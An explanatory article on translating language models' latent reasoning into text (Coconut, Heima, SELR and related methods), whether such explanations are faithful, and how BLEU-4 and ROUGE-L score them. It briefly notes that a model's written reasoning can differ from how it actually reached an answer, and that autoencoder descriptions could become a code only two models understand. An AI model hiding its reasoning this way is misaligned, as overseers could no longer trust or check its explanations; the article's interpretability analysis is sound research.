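# Decoding a model's hidden states into natural language, and what BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L show about the result

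## Hidden states, latent reasoning and what it means to check an explanation

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it does all its processing in between with numbers. Researchers have long tried to turn those numbers into something a person can read. Since 2024 they have had another reason to try, because some models now do part of their reasoning in numbers alone, without writing out the steps. Several groups train models to translate this hidden reasoning into sentences. They often grade the translation with BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which measure how much its wording overlaps with that of a worked solution from a dataset. A high score does not by itself show that the translation describes how the model got its answer.

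### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text and outputs a new vector for every position. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer, and many researchers call it an activation. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 48 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 4,800 hidden states, each a vector of 1,600 numbers.

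Words come back in only at the very end. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state *h* at the final position by a matrix *W*, the language model head, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(*W h*)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The choice of token is the only information from the final hidden state that goes into the next input.

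### Chain of thought

A model can make better use of this loop by writing down intermediate steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples into the prompt and found that large models then wrote out their own solutions step by step. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer, but when the example included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. These written steps before the answer are called a chain of thought.

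Writing out the steps before answering seems to help the model reach the answer. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. They also read 50 chains that had led one model to correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that 48 were sound and the other two had reached the right number by luck. They said a chain suggests how the model might have arrived at an answer, but left open how to fully describe the computation.

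### Coconut: reasoning without the words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the words out. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a special marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. The model computes its last-layer hidden state at that position as usual, but it skips the step of choosing a token and feeds the state itself back as the next input, in the place where an embedding would go. That input yields another hidden state, which goes back in turn. After a fixed number of rounds a second marker ends the latent mode and the model writes its answer in ordinary text. The input then looks like this:

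question, opening marker, *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ, closing marker, answer

Each *h* here is a latent thought, a hidden state used in place of a piece of written reasoning. The whole procedure is called latent reasoning. The transcript contains only the question and the answer.

Training starts from written solutions and gradually removes them. At stage *k*, latent thoughts replace the first *k* steps of each solution, with two thoughts per step in the arithmetic experiments. The model is trained only to predict the text that remains. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective encourages latent thoughts to help with that prediction, not to compress the sentences they replaced. A latent thought may still contain the missing sentence, but any attempt at decoding has to test whether it does.

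On GSM8K, a Coconut model built on GPT-2 answered 34.1% of problems correctly, compared with 42.9% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 16.5% for one that answered immediately. Coconut generated about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver must find a path through statements like "every X is a Y", Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. But a variant trained on the same schedule, and given blank "pause" tokens instead of its own hidden states, reached 96.6%, so the training schedule probably accounts for most of that gain. On GSM8K, the blank-token variant scored only 24.1%, so feeding back hidden states does appear to help there.

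CODI, a close relative of Coconut, trains a model that reasons in hidden states to give the right answer and to match, at chosen steps, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. The models in this literature are small. For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests both Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Reading a state without a trained decoder

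The simplest way to inspect a hidden state is to treat it as the state from which the model predicts its next token. This method, vocabulary projection, multiplies the state by *W* and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applying it to a model's middle layers is called the "logit lens", which often gives sensible guesses in later layers and nonsense in early ones. Coconut never uses *W* during its latent mode, but a researcher can still multiply its hidden states by *W*.

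*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives a good example of a solution that can be read from a model's latent thoughts. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The dataset's solution for her total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model, 3 and 10 rank second and third in the projection of the first latent thought, and 30 ranks first in the next. Then 5 and 8 appear in the fourth, 40 ranks first in the fifth, and 70 ranks first in the seventh. The model never writes a sentence, but someone who knows the solution can recognize it in these projections.

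To do this at scale, they wrote a search that works backwards from the answer and looks for each operand ahead of its result. Across four models, it found a complete valid solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems. It found solutions borrowed from other problems at most 8% of the time, so it does not simply find whatever it looks for. These figures depend on a generous rule that lets the search take operands straight from the question. Without that rule, the success rate for three of the four models drops to between 8% and 17%, because their latent thoughts mostly contain results and leave out the operands.

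Projection is also limited because it returns only single tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found the plus or times signs that would turn a list of numbers into a calculation. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* that decoding one token at a time gives a person very little to read.

In an earlier method, *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) turned a model's hidden states into sentences without additional training. They relied on a chat model's ability to summarize a passage in its prompt. They wrote a prompt with an instruction to summarize a message, put placeholder tokens where the message should be, and overwrote the placeholders at an early layer with a hidden state from a different run of the same model. The model then summarized the hidden state as if it were the message. This is self-decoding, in which the model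 that computed a state also puts it into words.

A fluent model can add details that the hidden state doesn't contain. If the state holds only "Mount Everest", the summary may also call it a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of the output by taking its probability with the hidden state in place and subtracting its probability without the state, given the same prompt and preceding words. Words with high scores come from the state, while words with scores near zero come from the model's general language patterns.

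Chen and colleagues tested the method on text adventures in which objects change condition. They asked the model to pick an object's true condition from two options, using a hidden state at the object's last mention. The descriptions were right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples. They describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information, which seems overstated because guessing would be right half the time.

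### Two round trips

Nobody has an independent record of what a hidden state means, so a researcher cannot directly check a description of it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) starts from this problem. The usual workaround is to convert a state to text, or text to a state, and back again, then compare the result with the original.

In text reconstruction, a model compresses a written solution, the reference text, into one or more hidden states, a decoder turns the states back into words, and the researcher compares those words with the reference. Heima, an early system of this kind, uses separate models to compress and to decode, while SELR, the system of Zhao and colleagues, trains one model to do both. SELR's model computes its latent thoughts from the question and never reads the reference, which the decoder learns to produce during training.

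In state reconstruction, one model describes a hidden state in words, a second model tries to rebuild the state from that description alone, and the researcher measures the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Natural language autoencoders work this way. The method needs no reference text, so it applies to states for which nobody has written a solution. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the goal of rebuilding the vector doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the state. In principle, the description could be in a code that only the two models can use.

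### Resemblance, content and use

Suppose a decoder takes the latent thoughts from Carmen's puzzle and returns "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70". We can ask three questions about that line, and the answers can differ.

The decoded text matches the reference perfectly here, but the reference gives only one solution, and a problem usually has more than one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had between 1 and 10 valid solutions for each problem, with a median of 5. When they searched the same hidden states of one Coconut model, they found the dataset's original solution in 54% of correct cases and some valid solution in 65%. An accurate description can therefore score lower if the model used a solution other than the reference.

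A match with the reference is limited evidence that the hidden state contains the information, because the decoder can produce much of the match on its own. It may solve the problem itself if it sees the question, and even without the question it has learned what solutions in the dataset tend to look like. Changing the input gives better evidence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe altered one number in a problem and checked whether the top number in the relevant latent thought changed to the new correct value. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a stricter reading test, which requires every intermediate result in the reference to appear in order. Its system, which has a dedicated decoder, passes on about half of the questions.

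Reading a hidden state cannot show whether the model used the information in it to reach its answer, because a state can hold information that nothing downstream depends on. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained Coconut on GPT-2 and then deleted the latent thoughts at test time. Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA. ProsQA is where Hao and colleagues had found their most striking pattern. The model's predictions spread over several branches of the puzzle after the first latent thought and narrowed after the next, which looked like a search through many paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found this pattern too, but the model solved the puzzles almost as well without the latent thoughts that carried it.

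Deleting thoughts is an imprecise test, as Aswal and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may have a second route to the same answer that takes over when the first is gone. A more precise test leaves the thoughts in place and checks whether the answer agrees with them. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* does this with pairs of nearly identical questions that differ in one intermediate value. The decoded reasoning usually reflects the changed value, and the final answer agrees with that reasoning far more often than in competing systems.

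An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the model's output. Faithfulness in this sense depends on what the model used, so evidence of resemblance or content is not enough to establish it. Other researchers apply the word more loosely, to findings about what a state contains. Chen and colleagues call a SelfIE description faithful when it matches the information in the state. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls latent thoughts "faithful, compressed encodings" because they line up with the hidden states of a model that writes its reasoning out.

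Written reasoning can be unfaithful, since a model may reach its answer by a different line of argument from the one it prints. A reference text is even further removed from the model's actual reasoning, because it comes from a dataset and does not record what the model under study did. Dilgren and Wiegreffe are similarly cautious about their own result, writing that finding a known solution in the latent thoughts does not prove that the model used it.

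## Training a model to put its own latent thoughts into words

Unlike SelfIE, Heima and SELR train their decoders on worked solutions. Heima's decoders receive different inputs from SELR's, which affects how much of a decoded text must have come from the hidden state.

### Heima: one token for each stage of reasoning

In *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Heima from LLaVA-CoT, an 11-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. Before answering, LLaVA-CoT writes a summary of the task, a caption describing the picture, and a passage of reasoning. Heima learns to replace each of these with a single special token, using a different token for each kind of passage.

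Training replaces the written passages with tokens gradually, much as in Coconut. The model first trains with the summary, caption and reasoning all written out. Then a token replaces the summary, and the model learns to predict that token, the remaining text and the answer. Later stages replace the caption and then the reasoning, and an extra round repeats the training with all three replaced. Replacing everything at once lowered average accuracy on six picture benchmarks from 58.0% to 56.3%, and leaving out the extra round lowered it to 56.6%.

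LLaVA-CoT averaged 61.1%, about three points higher than Heima, but Heima generated only 13 to 17 tokens on most of the benchmarks, compared with roughly 150 to 220 for LLaVA-CoT. Shen and colleagues describe Heima's accuracy as comparable or better. It was better on one benchmark, MMBench (72.8% against 70.7%), but worse on the mathematical questions of MathVista (43.6% against 50.9%).

The three special tokens are the same for every question, so any information about a particular picture is in the hidden states that the model computes at their positions. Heima's decoders read the last-layer state at each token. Coconut feeds that state back into the model, whereas Heima's next input is the ordinary embedding of the next token. In a standard transformer, later positions can draw on every layer's input at an earlier position, but never on the last layer's output. The answer therefore doesn't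 depend directly on the vector that Heima's decoders put into words, although the earlier-layer states that produce this vector can affect the answer.

### What Heima's decoders receive

Each of the three special tokens has its own decoder, a language model that cannot process images. To train one, Shen and colleagues freeze Heima, run it on a picture and a question, and save the last-layer hidden state *h* at the token. They then write a prompt that contains the question and a request to explain the token, and put *h* where the token's embedding would go. The decoder learns to write the original passage by maximizing

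log p(passage | request, question, *h*)

In one example, the picture shows a black BMW, and the question is which brand it is and which visual cues indicate that. The decoded caption describes a sleek, modern sports car with a black exterior and a logo like a cross with a circle. The decoder had no access to the picture and the question doesn't mention a color, so "black" probably came from the hidden state, though one example can't rule out a good guess. The decoded summary is much weaker evidence because it describes a plan to identify the brand from logos, color schemes and design elements, which a language model could write from the question alone.

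Shen and colleagues include the question because they think one hidden state is not enough to guide a decoder back to the original passage. As a result, nobody can tell from the output which parts came from the state. *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, the version published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds an analysis based on information theory and concludes from the decoded passages that the compression loses very little information. The question apparently remains in the prompt, since Papernotes' unofficial summary of this version lists it among the decoder's inputs.

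If that is right, the conclusion is too strong. Papernotes defines the relevant quantity as the information about the answer that the written reasoning has and the thinking tokens lack, given the question and picture. A decoded passage can resemble the original because the decoder filled in the predictable parts from the question, and that resemblance would not measure the missing information.

### SELR: the same model reasons and decodes

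Zhao and colleagues object to separate decoders for two reasons. First, the decoders add a lot of parameters. Heima needs four models to reason and explain, and each of its decoders has 8 billion parameters. Second, the explanation may diverge from the reasoning because a different model produces it. SELR uses one model for both jobs. Its image version is a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion parameters, and its text version is a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion.

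SELR uses the same reasoning loop as Coconut, except that its picture version puts an image before the question. After *l* rounds, the model has *l* latent thoughts, h₁ to hₗ, between an opening and a closing marker. It then writes its answer.

The same model decodes its latent thoughts by running again on a new input. The input contains an instruction to provide the reasoning encoded in the vectors, followed by the latent thoughts between the two markers. It does not include the image or the question.

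### The three losses

SELR's training objectives are all cross-entropy losses. For each token of a target text, the model assigns a probability to the correct token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so it reaches zero only if the model is certain of every correct token. Let A be the answer, R the whole reference text, Rᵢ its *i*-th step, and |·| the number of tokens in a text. The losses are:

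Answer Loss = −(1/|A|) log p(A | image, question, h₁, …, hₗ)

Full CoT Loss = −(1/|R|) log p(R | instruction, h₁, …, hₗ)

Single Step Loss = −(1/|Rᵢ|) log p(Rᵢ | instruction, hᵢ)

For Carmen's puzzles, the Full CoT Loss requires the model to write all three equations in the reference text from all of its latent thoughts. Under the Single Step Loss, it might have to write 5 × 8 = 40 from the second latent thought alone.

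SELR's training pushes the latent thoughts to hold more information than Coconut's training does. Most of the models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched could leave operands such as 5 and 8 out of their latent thoughts, because the question was still in their input. SELR's decoder doesn't receive the question, so a second latent thought that holds only the result, 40, will produce a high Single Step Loss.

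SELR trains reasoning and decoding together, so its decoding losses change the latent thoughts as well as the model's skill at reading them, as Zhao and colleagues intend. In Heima, by contrast, the hidden states are fixed before the decoders start to learn. SELR's latent thoughts are readable partly because training made them so, and success in decoding them does not imply that the latent thoughts of an ordinary Coconut model are as readable.

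A decoder that isn't given the question can't solve the problem again from its text, but it might recover what it needs from the latent thoughts. Zhao and colleagues want these to carry all the context that the solution needs, and that context could include the numbers in the question and what must be found. A decoder that recovered this information could work out the solution as it wrote, regardless of what the latent thoughts had contributed to the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues show one case consistent with this, in which the decoded solution is right but the model's own answer is wrong.

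### Choosing which step to decode

Zhao and colleagues compare two ways of picking the single solution step used at a time in training with the Single Step Loss. Uniform sampling makes each of the K steps equally likely. Exponential sampling makes each step twice as likely as the one before, to concentrate training on the later steps, which Zhao and colleagues consider harder.

The printed formula for exponential sampling is p(i) = 2^i / (2^(K+1) − 1), but these probabilities do not sum to one. With three steps, they are 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, which total 14/15. The denominator should be 2^(K+1) − 2, which gives 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The ratios between steps are the same either way, so this is probably a slip in the formula.

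### How many latent thoughts, and in what order to train

The Single Step Loss requires exactly one latent thought for each written step. During training, the dataset gives the number of steps, so the model can produce that many thoughts. Zhao and colleagues call this variable latent length. The number of steps in a new problem is unknown, and they found it very hard to train the model to stop by itself, so all their models produce a preset number of thoughts when tested.

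A model trained with variable length performs badly when the preset number of latent thoughts is wrong. One such model solved 58.33% of SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, with one latent thought and 26.33% with five. Zhao and colleagues report results for the best preset on each benchmark, which makes these models look better than they would in practice, since a user would not know the best preset in advance.

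The alternative is to fix the length during training too. The text version of SELR uses six thoughts, to match Coconut. In a short trial on GSM8K, accuracy was 18.12% with two thoughts, 22.74% with four, 31.69% with six and 31.54% with eight. Zhao and colleagues consider six the best balance. On MultiArith, another arithmetic dataset, accuracy rose from 61.11% with six thoughts to 70.00% with eight.

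One-stage SELR trains with a fixed length throughout and adds the Answer Loss and Full CoT Loss with equal weight. Two-stage SELR begins with variable length, the Answer Loss and the Single Step Loss, so that the model learns to encode one step in each latent thought. It then switches to six thoughts and replaces the Single Step Loss with the Full CoT Loss. After the switch, training no longer ties each thought to a particular step, so a person can decode the six thoughts into a whole solution but can't assume that the second thought still holds the second equation.

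The picture version keeps each latent thought tied to one passage. The first thought always encodes the summary, the second the caption and the third the reasoning. Because every training example has these same three passages, as in LLaVA-CoT, three latent thoughts are always the right number, and two-stage training can use the Single Step Loss throughout. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the second stage is therefore almost the same as the first.

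### Accuracy on pictures

On the six picture benchmarks that Heima had used, Zhao and colleagues found that a model reasoned better when it also had to make its latent thoughts readable, even though it used the same vectors for both tasks. They also retrained Heima at the 3-billion-parameter size, starting from the model in the second row below, which had already learned to write out its reasoning. The SELR versions start from the untouched base model.

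| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 62.86 | 49.92 |
| Trained to write out its reasoning | 61.25 | 218.78 |
| Heima, retrained | 60.94 | 22.84 |
| SELR, Answer Loss only | 61.50 | 15.58 |
| SELR, one-stage | 63.72 | 15.72 |
| SELR, two-stage, uniform sampling | 63.47 | 13.32 |
| SELR, two-stage, exponential sampling | 63.31 | 13.47 |

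Comparing one-stage SELR with the version that uses only the Answer Loss isolates the effect of the decoding loss, which raised the benchmark average by 2.22 points. More than 40% of that gain comes from MMVet, where accuracy rose from 36.38% to 41.88%, while accuracy on MMBench fell slightly. The two-stage versions also beat the Answer Loss alone, by 1.8 to 2 points, but their gains are spread differently across the benchmarks. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the scores come with no estimate of how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

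The advantage over the unmodified base model is smaller, at 0.86 points, and nearly disappears with a larger model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, one-stage SELR averaged 67.65% and the base model 67.54%.

They also trained SELR on a different dataset, VisualWebInstruct-Verified, to check that the method did not depend on the three-passage format. SELR averaged 59.84%, compared with 48.42% for a model trained to write out its reasoning on the same data, and they conclude that the method works with any format. But their comparison leaves out the base model, which averaged three points higher than SELR in the table above and was more accurate on all six benchmarks. Training SELR on this dataset therefore lowered the model's average accuracy, though by less than training on written reasoning did.

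SELR's clearest benefit on pictures is speed. Zhao and colleagues report responses up to 8.7 times faster, based on MathVista, where SELR took 0.81 seconds per question and the model trained to write out its reasoning took 7.05. The base model took 1.64 seconds, about twice as long as SELR. These times and token counts don't include decoding, so reading the reasoning for every answer would require generating that text as well.

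### Accuracy on arithmetic

The text version of SELR trains on an enlarged version of GSM8K with 385,000 problems, in which each solution step is a single equation. In this setting, latent reasoning performs much worse than written reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 64.06 | 66.67 | 98.33 |
| Written reasoning, cut off after six tokens | 10.31 | 50.67 | 50.00 |
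| SELR, two-stage | 42.46 | 49.67 | 81.67 |
| SELR, two-stage, uniform sampling | 37.30 | 46.00 | 76.11 |
| SELR, two-stage, no Single Step Loss | 37.98 | 52.67 | 76.11 |
| SELR, one-stage | 35.03 | 46.33 | 70.00 |
| SELR, one-stage, no Full CoT Loss | 33.97 | 40.33 | 64.44 |
| Coconut, retrained | 30.83 | 36.33 | 80.00 |
| CoLaR | 40.1 | 54.9 | 91.3 |

On GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues' model scores more than 20 points below text-based reasoning, although they tell a general audience that SELR matches or beats it on picture and math benchmarks.

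The paper attributes this gap to how much reasoning each model does. Its written-reasoning model uses more than 150 tokens per problem, while SELR uses six latent thoughts. When the researchers cut the written reasoning off after six tokens and made the model answer, its GSM8K accuracy dropped to 10.31%, a quarter of SELR's. They infer that written reasoning owes its advantage to length and that SELR encodes reasoning far more efficiently.

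Latent reasoning probably does more per step than text, but this experiment can't fairly estimate how much more, because its text baseline wasn't trained for brevity. Six tokens are barely enough for one short equation, and the baseline had learned to write complete solutions, so the cutoff stopped it partway through. SELR, in contrast, was trained with exactly six thoughts. Even so, the interrupted baseline was slightly ahead of SELR on SVAMP, where the problems are short. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to write brief solutions could do well. Their GPT-2 model, which is older than SELR's Llama, solved 42.9% of GSM8K with written solutions of about 25 tokens, almost the same accuracy as SELR.

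The table also shows how the decoding losses affect arithmetic performance. Removing the Full CoT Loss from one-stage SELR lowers the score by only about one point on GSM8K but by about six on SVAMP and MultiArith. Including the Single Step Loss in the first stage adds 4.48 points on GSM8K with exponential sampling. With uniform sampling, a model trained with this loss does no better on any of the three benchmarks than one trained without it, and it does considerably worse on SVAMP.

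The benefit seems to depend on spending most of the training on the last steps. The last step of an arithmetic solution usually contains the final answer, as in Carmen's 30 + 40 = 70, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at storing the answer in a latent thought rather than from readable intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the difficulty of the later steps, but they do not test the two explanations against each other.

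### Other ways to use a decoder

Zhao and colleagues overstate the difference between their system and earlier latent-reasoning systems, including Coconut and CoLaR, when they write that the earlier ones cannot decode their latent thoughts at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered whole solutions from Coconut models without a trained decoder. The latent thoughts of CoLaR, introduced in *Think Silently, Think Fast* (2025), are even easier to read in some cases. CoLaR compresses several consecutive tokens of written reasoning into each latent thought, which is roughly a scaled sum of those tokens' embeddings, so a researcher can compare the thought with every embedding in the vocabulary and list the closest matches.

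In one GSM8K example, CoLaR produced seven latent thoughts whose nearest tokens spelled out the correct calculation, 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. When *Think Silently, Think Fast* packed more tokens into each thought, punctuation-like symbols no longer appeared among the nearest tokens. These examples come from a case study that does not report how often the method fails. SELR produces connected text, which a list of nearest tokens does not provide when a step runs to several sentences.

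In *SIM-CoT*, Xilin Wei and colleagues (2025) attach an extra decoder to a latent-reasoning model during training and teach it to write the solution step that matches each latent thought. They found that this made training more stable and raised the accuracy of both Coconut and CODI. The model does not need the decoder to answer questions, so they remove it after training, though a researcher can keep it to inspect the latent thoughts. Because the decoder is separate from the model, these gains suggest that the benefit of reconstructing written steps does not depend on self-decoding.

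PLaT, from *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), separates reasoning from decoding more fully. One part of the system computes a series of latent planning states, and a separate decoder turns them into text when needed. Like SELR's decoder, it remains available while the system is in use, but it does not also do the reasoning.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

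Zhao and colleagues argue that self-decoding brings the explanation closer to the computation because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the explanation. They note that SELR's decoded summaries and captions resemble the reference texts more closely than Heima's do, even though Heima's decoders are more than twice as large.

That comparison cannot show that self-decoding is the cause. SELR's latent thoughts were trained to be decodable, unlike Heima's. SELR also feeds each latent thought back into the model, while Heima reads out a vector that the rest of the computation never receives. The decoders start from different models and receive different prompts. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test that isolates the effect of self-decoding, which would require training a separate decoder together with SELR's reasoner, giving it the same latent thoughts and instruction, and comparing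 the results.

Sharing parameters also doesn't guarantee that SELR uses the latent thoughts in the same way in both runs. The inputs are different, and a model can do very different things with the same parameters. SELR uses the latent thoughts to answer the question in the reasoning run and to produce text that resembles a worked solution in the decoding run, so it could rely on different information in the same vectors for each.

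In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) study more directly whether a model has privileged access to its own internals, meaning that it can learn to explain them better than another model can. They trained models to describe what information an internal feature of a target model encodes, how changes to the target's hidden states affect its output, and which parts of the input influence its answer. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct descriptions. Each explainer started as either a copy of the target model or a different model.

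Explainers trained on tens of thousands of examples could describe cases they had not seen. A model generally explained itself better than a different model did, even when the different model was more capable. A plausible reason is that a copy of the target already processes hidden states in the target's own format, while a different model must first learn to translate them.

This gives some support to the idea behind SELR, but it comes from a different setting. Li and colleagues studied the internals of models that reason in the ordinary way, and a latent thought that a model has trained to feed back to itself may behave differently. Their explainers also learned to match the output of other interpretability methods, so they would inherit any errors in those methods. But that output was at least derived from the model under study, while SELR's decoder learns to match a solution from a dataset.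 Even a model with excellent access to its own latent thoughts would learn to produce the dataset's solution, whether or not it had reasoned that way.

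## How BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L score a decoded text

Zhao and colleagues grade SELR's decoded passages with five measures, including BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translations, and two years later Lin introduced ROUGE to grade summaries. Both measures were attractive mainly because they saved human labor. Lin estimates in *ROUGE* (2004) that even simple manual grading would take more than 3,000 hours at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly contest for summarization systems.

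One of the problems that Zhao and colleagues gave SELR makes a convenient example. A ship travels at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM, so it covers 3 × 10 = 30 miles before turning back. Suppose the reference text for this step is:

"the ship sails for 3 hours at 10 mph so it covers 30 miles"

One decoder returns a copy with a single mistake:

"the ship sails for 3 hours at 10 mph so it covers 13 miles"

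Another returns a correct paraphrase:

"sailing three hours at ten miles per hour takes her thirty miles"

The false copy scores 0.86 on BLEU-4 and 0.93 on ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match. The true paraphrase scores 0 and 0.23.

### BLEU-4

BLEU-4 counts n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words, for each *n* from one to four. The precision pₙ is the share of the decoded text's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

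pₙ = (matching n-grams in the decoded text, after clipping) / (all n-grams in the decoded text)

Clipping limits how many times an n-gram can count as a match to the number of times it occurs in the reference. The paraphrase contains "miles" twice but the reference contains it once, so only one occurrence counts. Without clipping, a decoder could reach perfect one-word precision by repeating only the word "miles".

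Precision alone would also reward very short texts. The fragment "it covers 30 miles" has perfect precision at all four lengths, although it leaves out most of the reference. BLEU therefore applies a brevity penalty BP, which depends on the number of words *c* in the decoded text and the number *r* in the reference:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

With 4 words against 14, the penalty cuts the fragment's score from 1 to 0.08. The full formula multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

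BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The counts for the two decoded texts are:

| | False copy | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Words in decoded text | 14 | 12 |
| Matching single words | 13 of 14 | 3 of 12 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 11 of 13 | 1 of 11 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 10 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Matching four-word sequences | 9 of 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.846 |
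| BLEU-4 | 0.856 | 0 |

The wrong number in the copy causes mismatches in one word ("13"), two two-word sequences ("covers 13" and "13 miles"), two three-word sequences ("it covers 13" and "covers 13 miles"), and two four-word sequences ("so it covers 13" and "it covers 13 miles"). Everything else matches. The product of the four precisions is 0.536, and its fourth root is 0.856.

The paraphrase shares only "hours", "at", one "miles" and the two-word sequence "hours at" with the reference. It has no three-word match, so p₃ is zero. This makes the geometric mean zero, so BLEU-4 is zero whatever the brevity penalty.

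How much a wrong word lowers BLEU-4 depends on where the word is, not on how much it matters. If the decoder had kept the correct 30 but written "and" in place of "so", the meaning would hardly change. But "so" is further from the end of the sentence than 30 and therefore belongs to more of the longer sequences. Replacing it breaks three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences, and BLEU-4 falls to 0.78, lower than the score for the copy with the wrong distance.

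### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. A program can find its length by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS for the first *i* words of the reference and the first *j* words of the decoded text. L is zero if *i* or *j* is zero, and the other entries follow from two rules:

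If word *i* of the reference equals word *j* of the decoded text, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.

Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

The last entry in the table is the LCS length for the whole texts. With *m* words in the reference and *n* in the decoded text, Lin defines a recall R, a precision P and a combined score F:

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²) R P / (R + β² P)

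The number β sets how much weight recall gets relative to precision. The ROUGE-L score is F, which simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n) when β = 1.

The false copy has a longest common subsequence (LCS) of 13 words with the reference, all except the wrong number. Recall and precision are both 13/14, so ROUGE-L is 0.929. For the paraphrase, the LCS is three words, "hours", "at" and "miles". Recall is 3/14, precision is 3/12, and ROUGE-L is 6/26, or 0.231.

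ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so it handles the paraphrase a little better than BLEU-4 does, but it still depends on exact words and their order. Lin illustrates this with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three of four words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom, correctly ranks lower but still scores 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the LCS can include either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

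### Choices that change a score

Papers often report "the" BLEU score as if there were only one. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, shows that the name covers a family of measures with different settings, and that many papers don't say which settings they used. He checked seven well-known translation papers and could not clearly determine the configuration of four. The ship example shows how much some of these settings can matter, along with similar ones for ROUGE-L:

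| Measure and setting | False copy | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, no smoothing | 0.86 | 0 |
| BLEU-4, exponential smoothing | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-4, add-one smoothing | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| BLEU-4, number words converted to digits, no smoothing | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, β = 1, word endings removed | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L, β = 1, number words converted to digits | 0.93 | 0.46 |

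No setting in the table puts the paraphrase ahead of the false copy.

**Tokenization and other preprocessing.** Before a program can count matches, it has to split the text into tokens. SELR's decoded arithmetic contains equations without spaces, such as "3*10=30". If the program splits only at spaces, a decoded "3*10=13" is one token and doesn't match "3*10=30". If it also separates the numbers and symbols, four of the five tokens match.

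Post measured this effect on the output of one translation system. The same German-to-English translations scored 31.2 with a common tokenizer and 33.0 with the official tokenization of WMT, a yearly translation contest. Converting everything to lower case raised the second score to 34.2. For comparison, the published BLEU-4 scores of Heima and SELR on reasoning passages are less than half a point apart.

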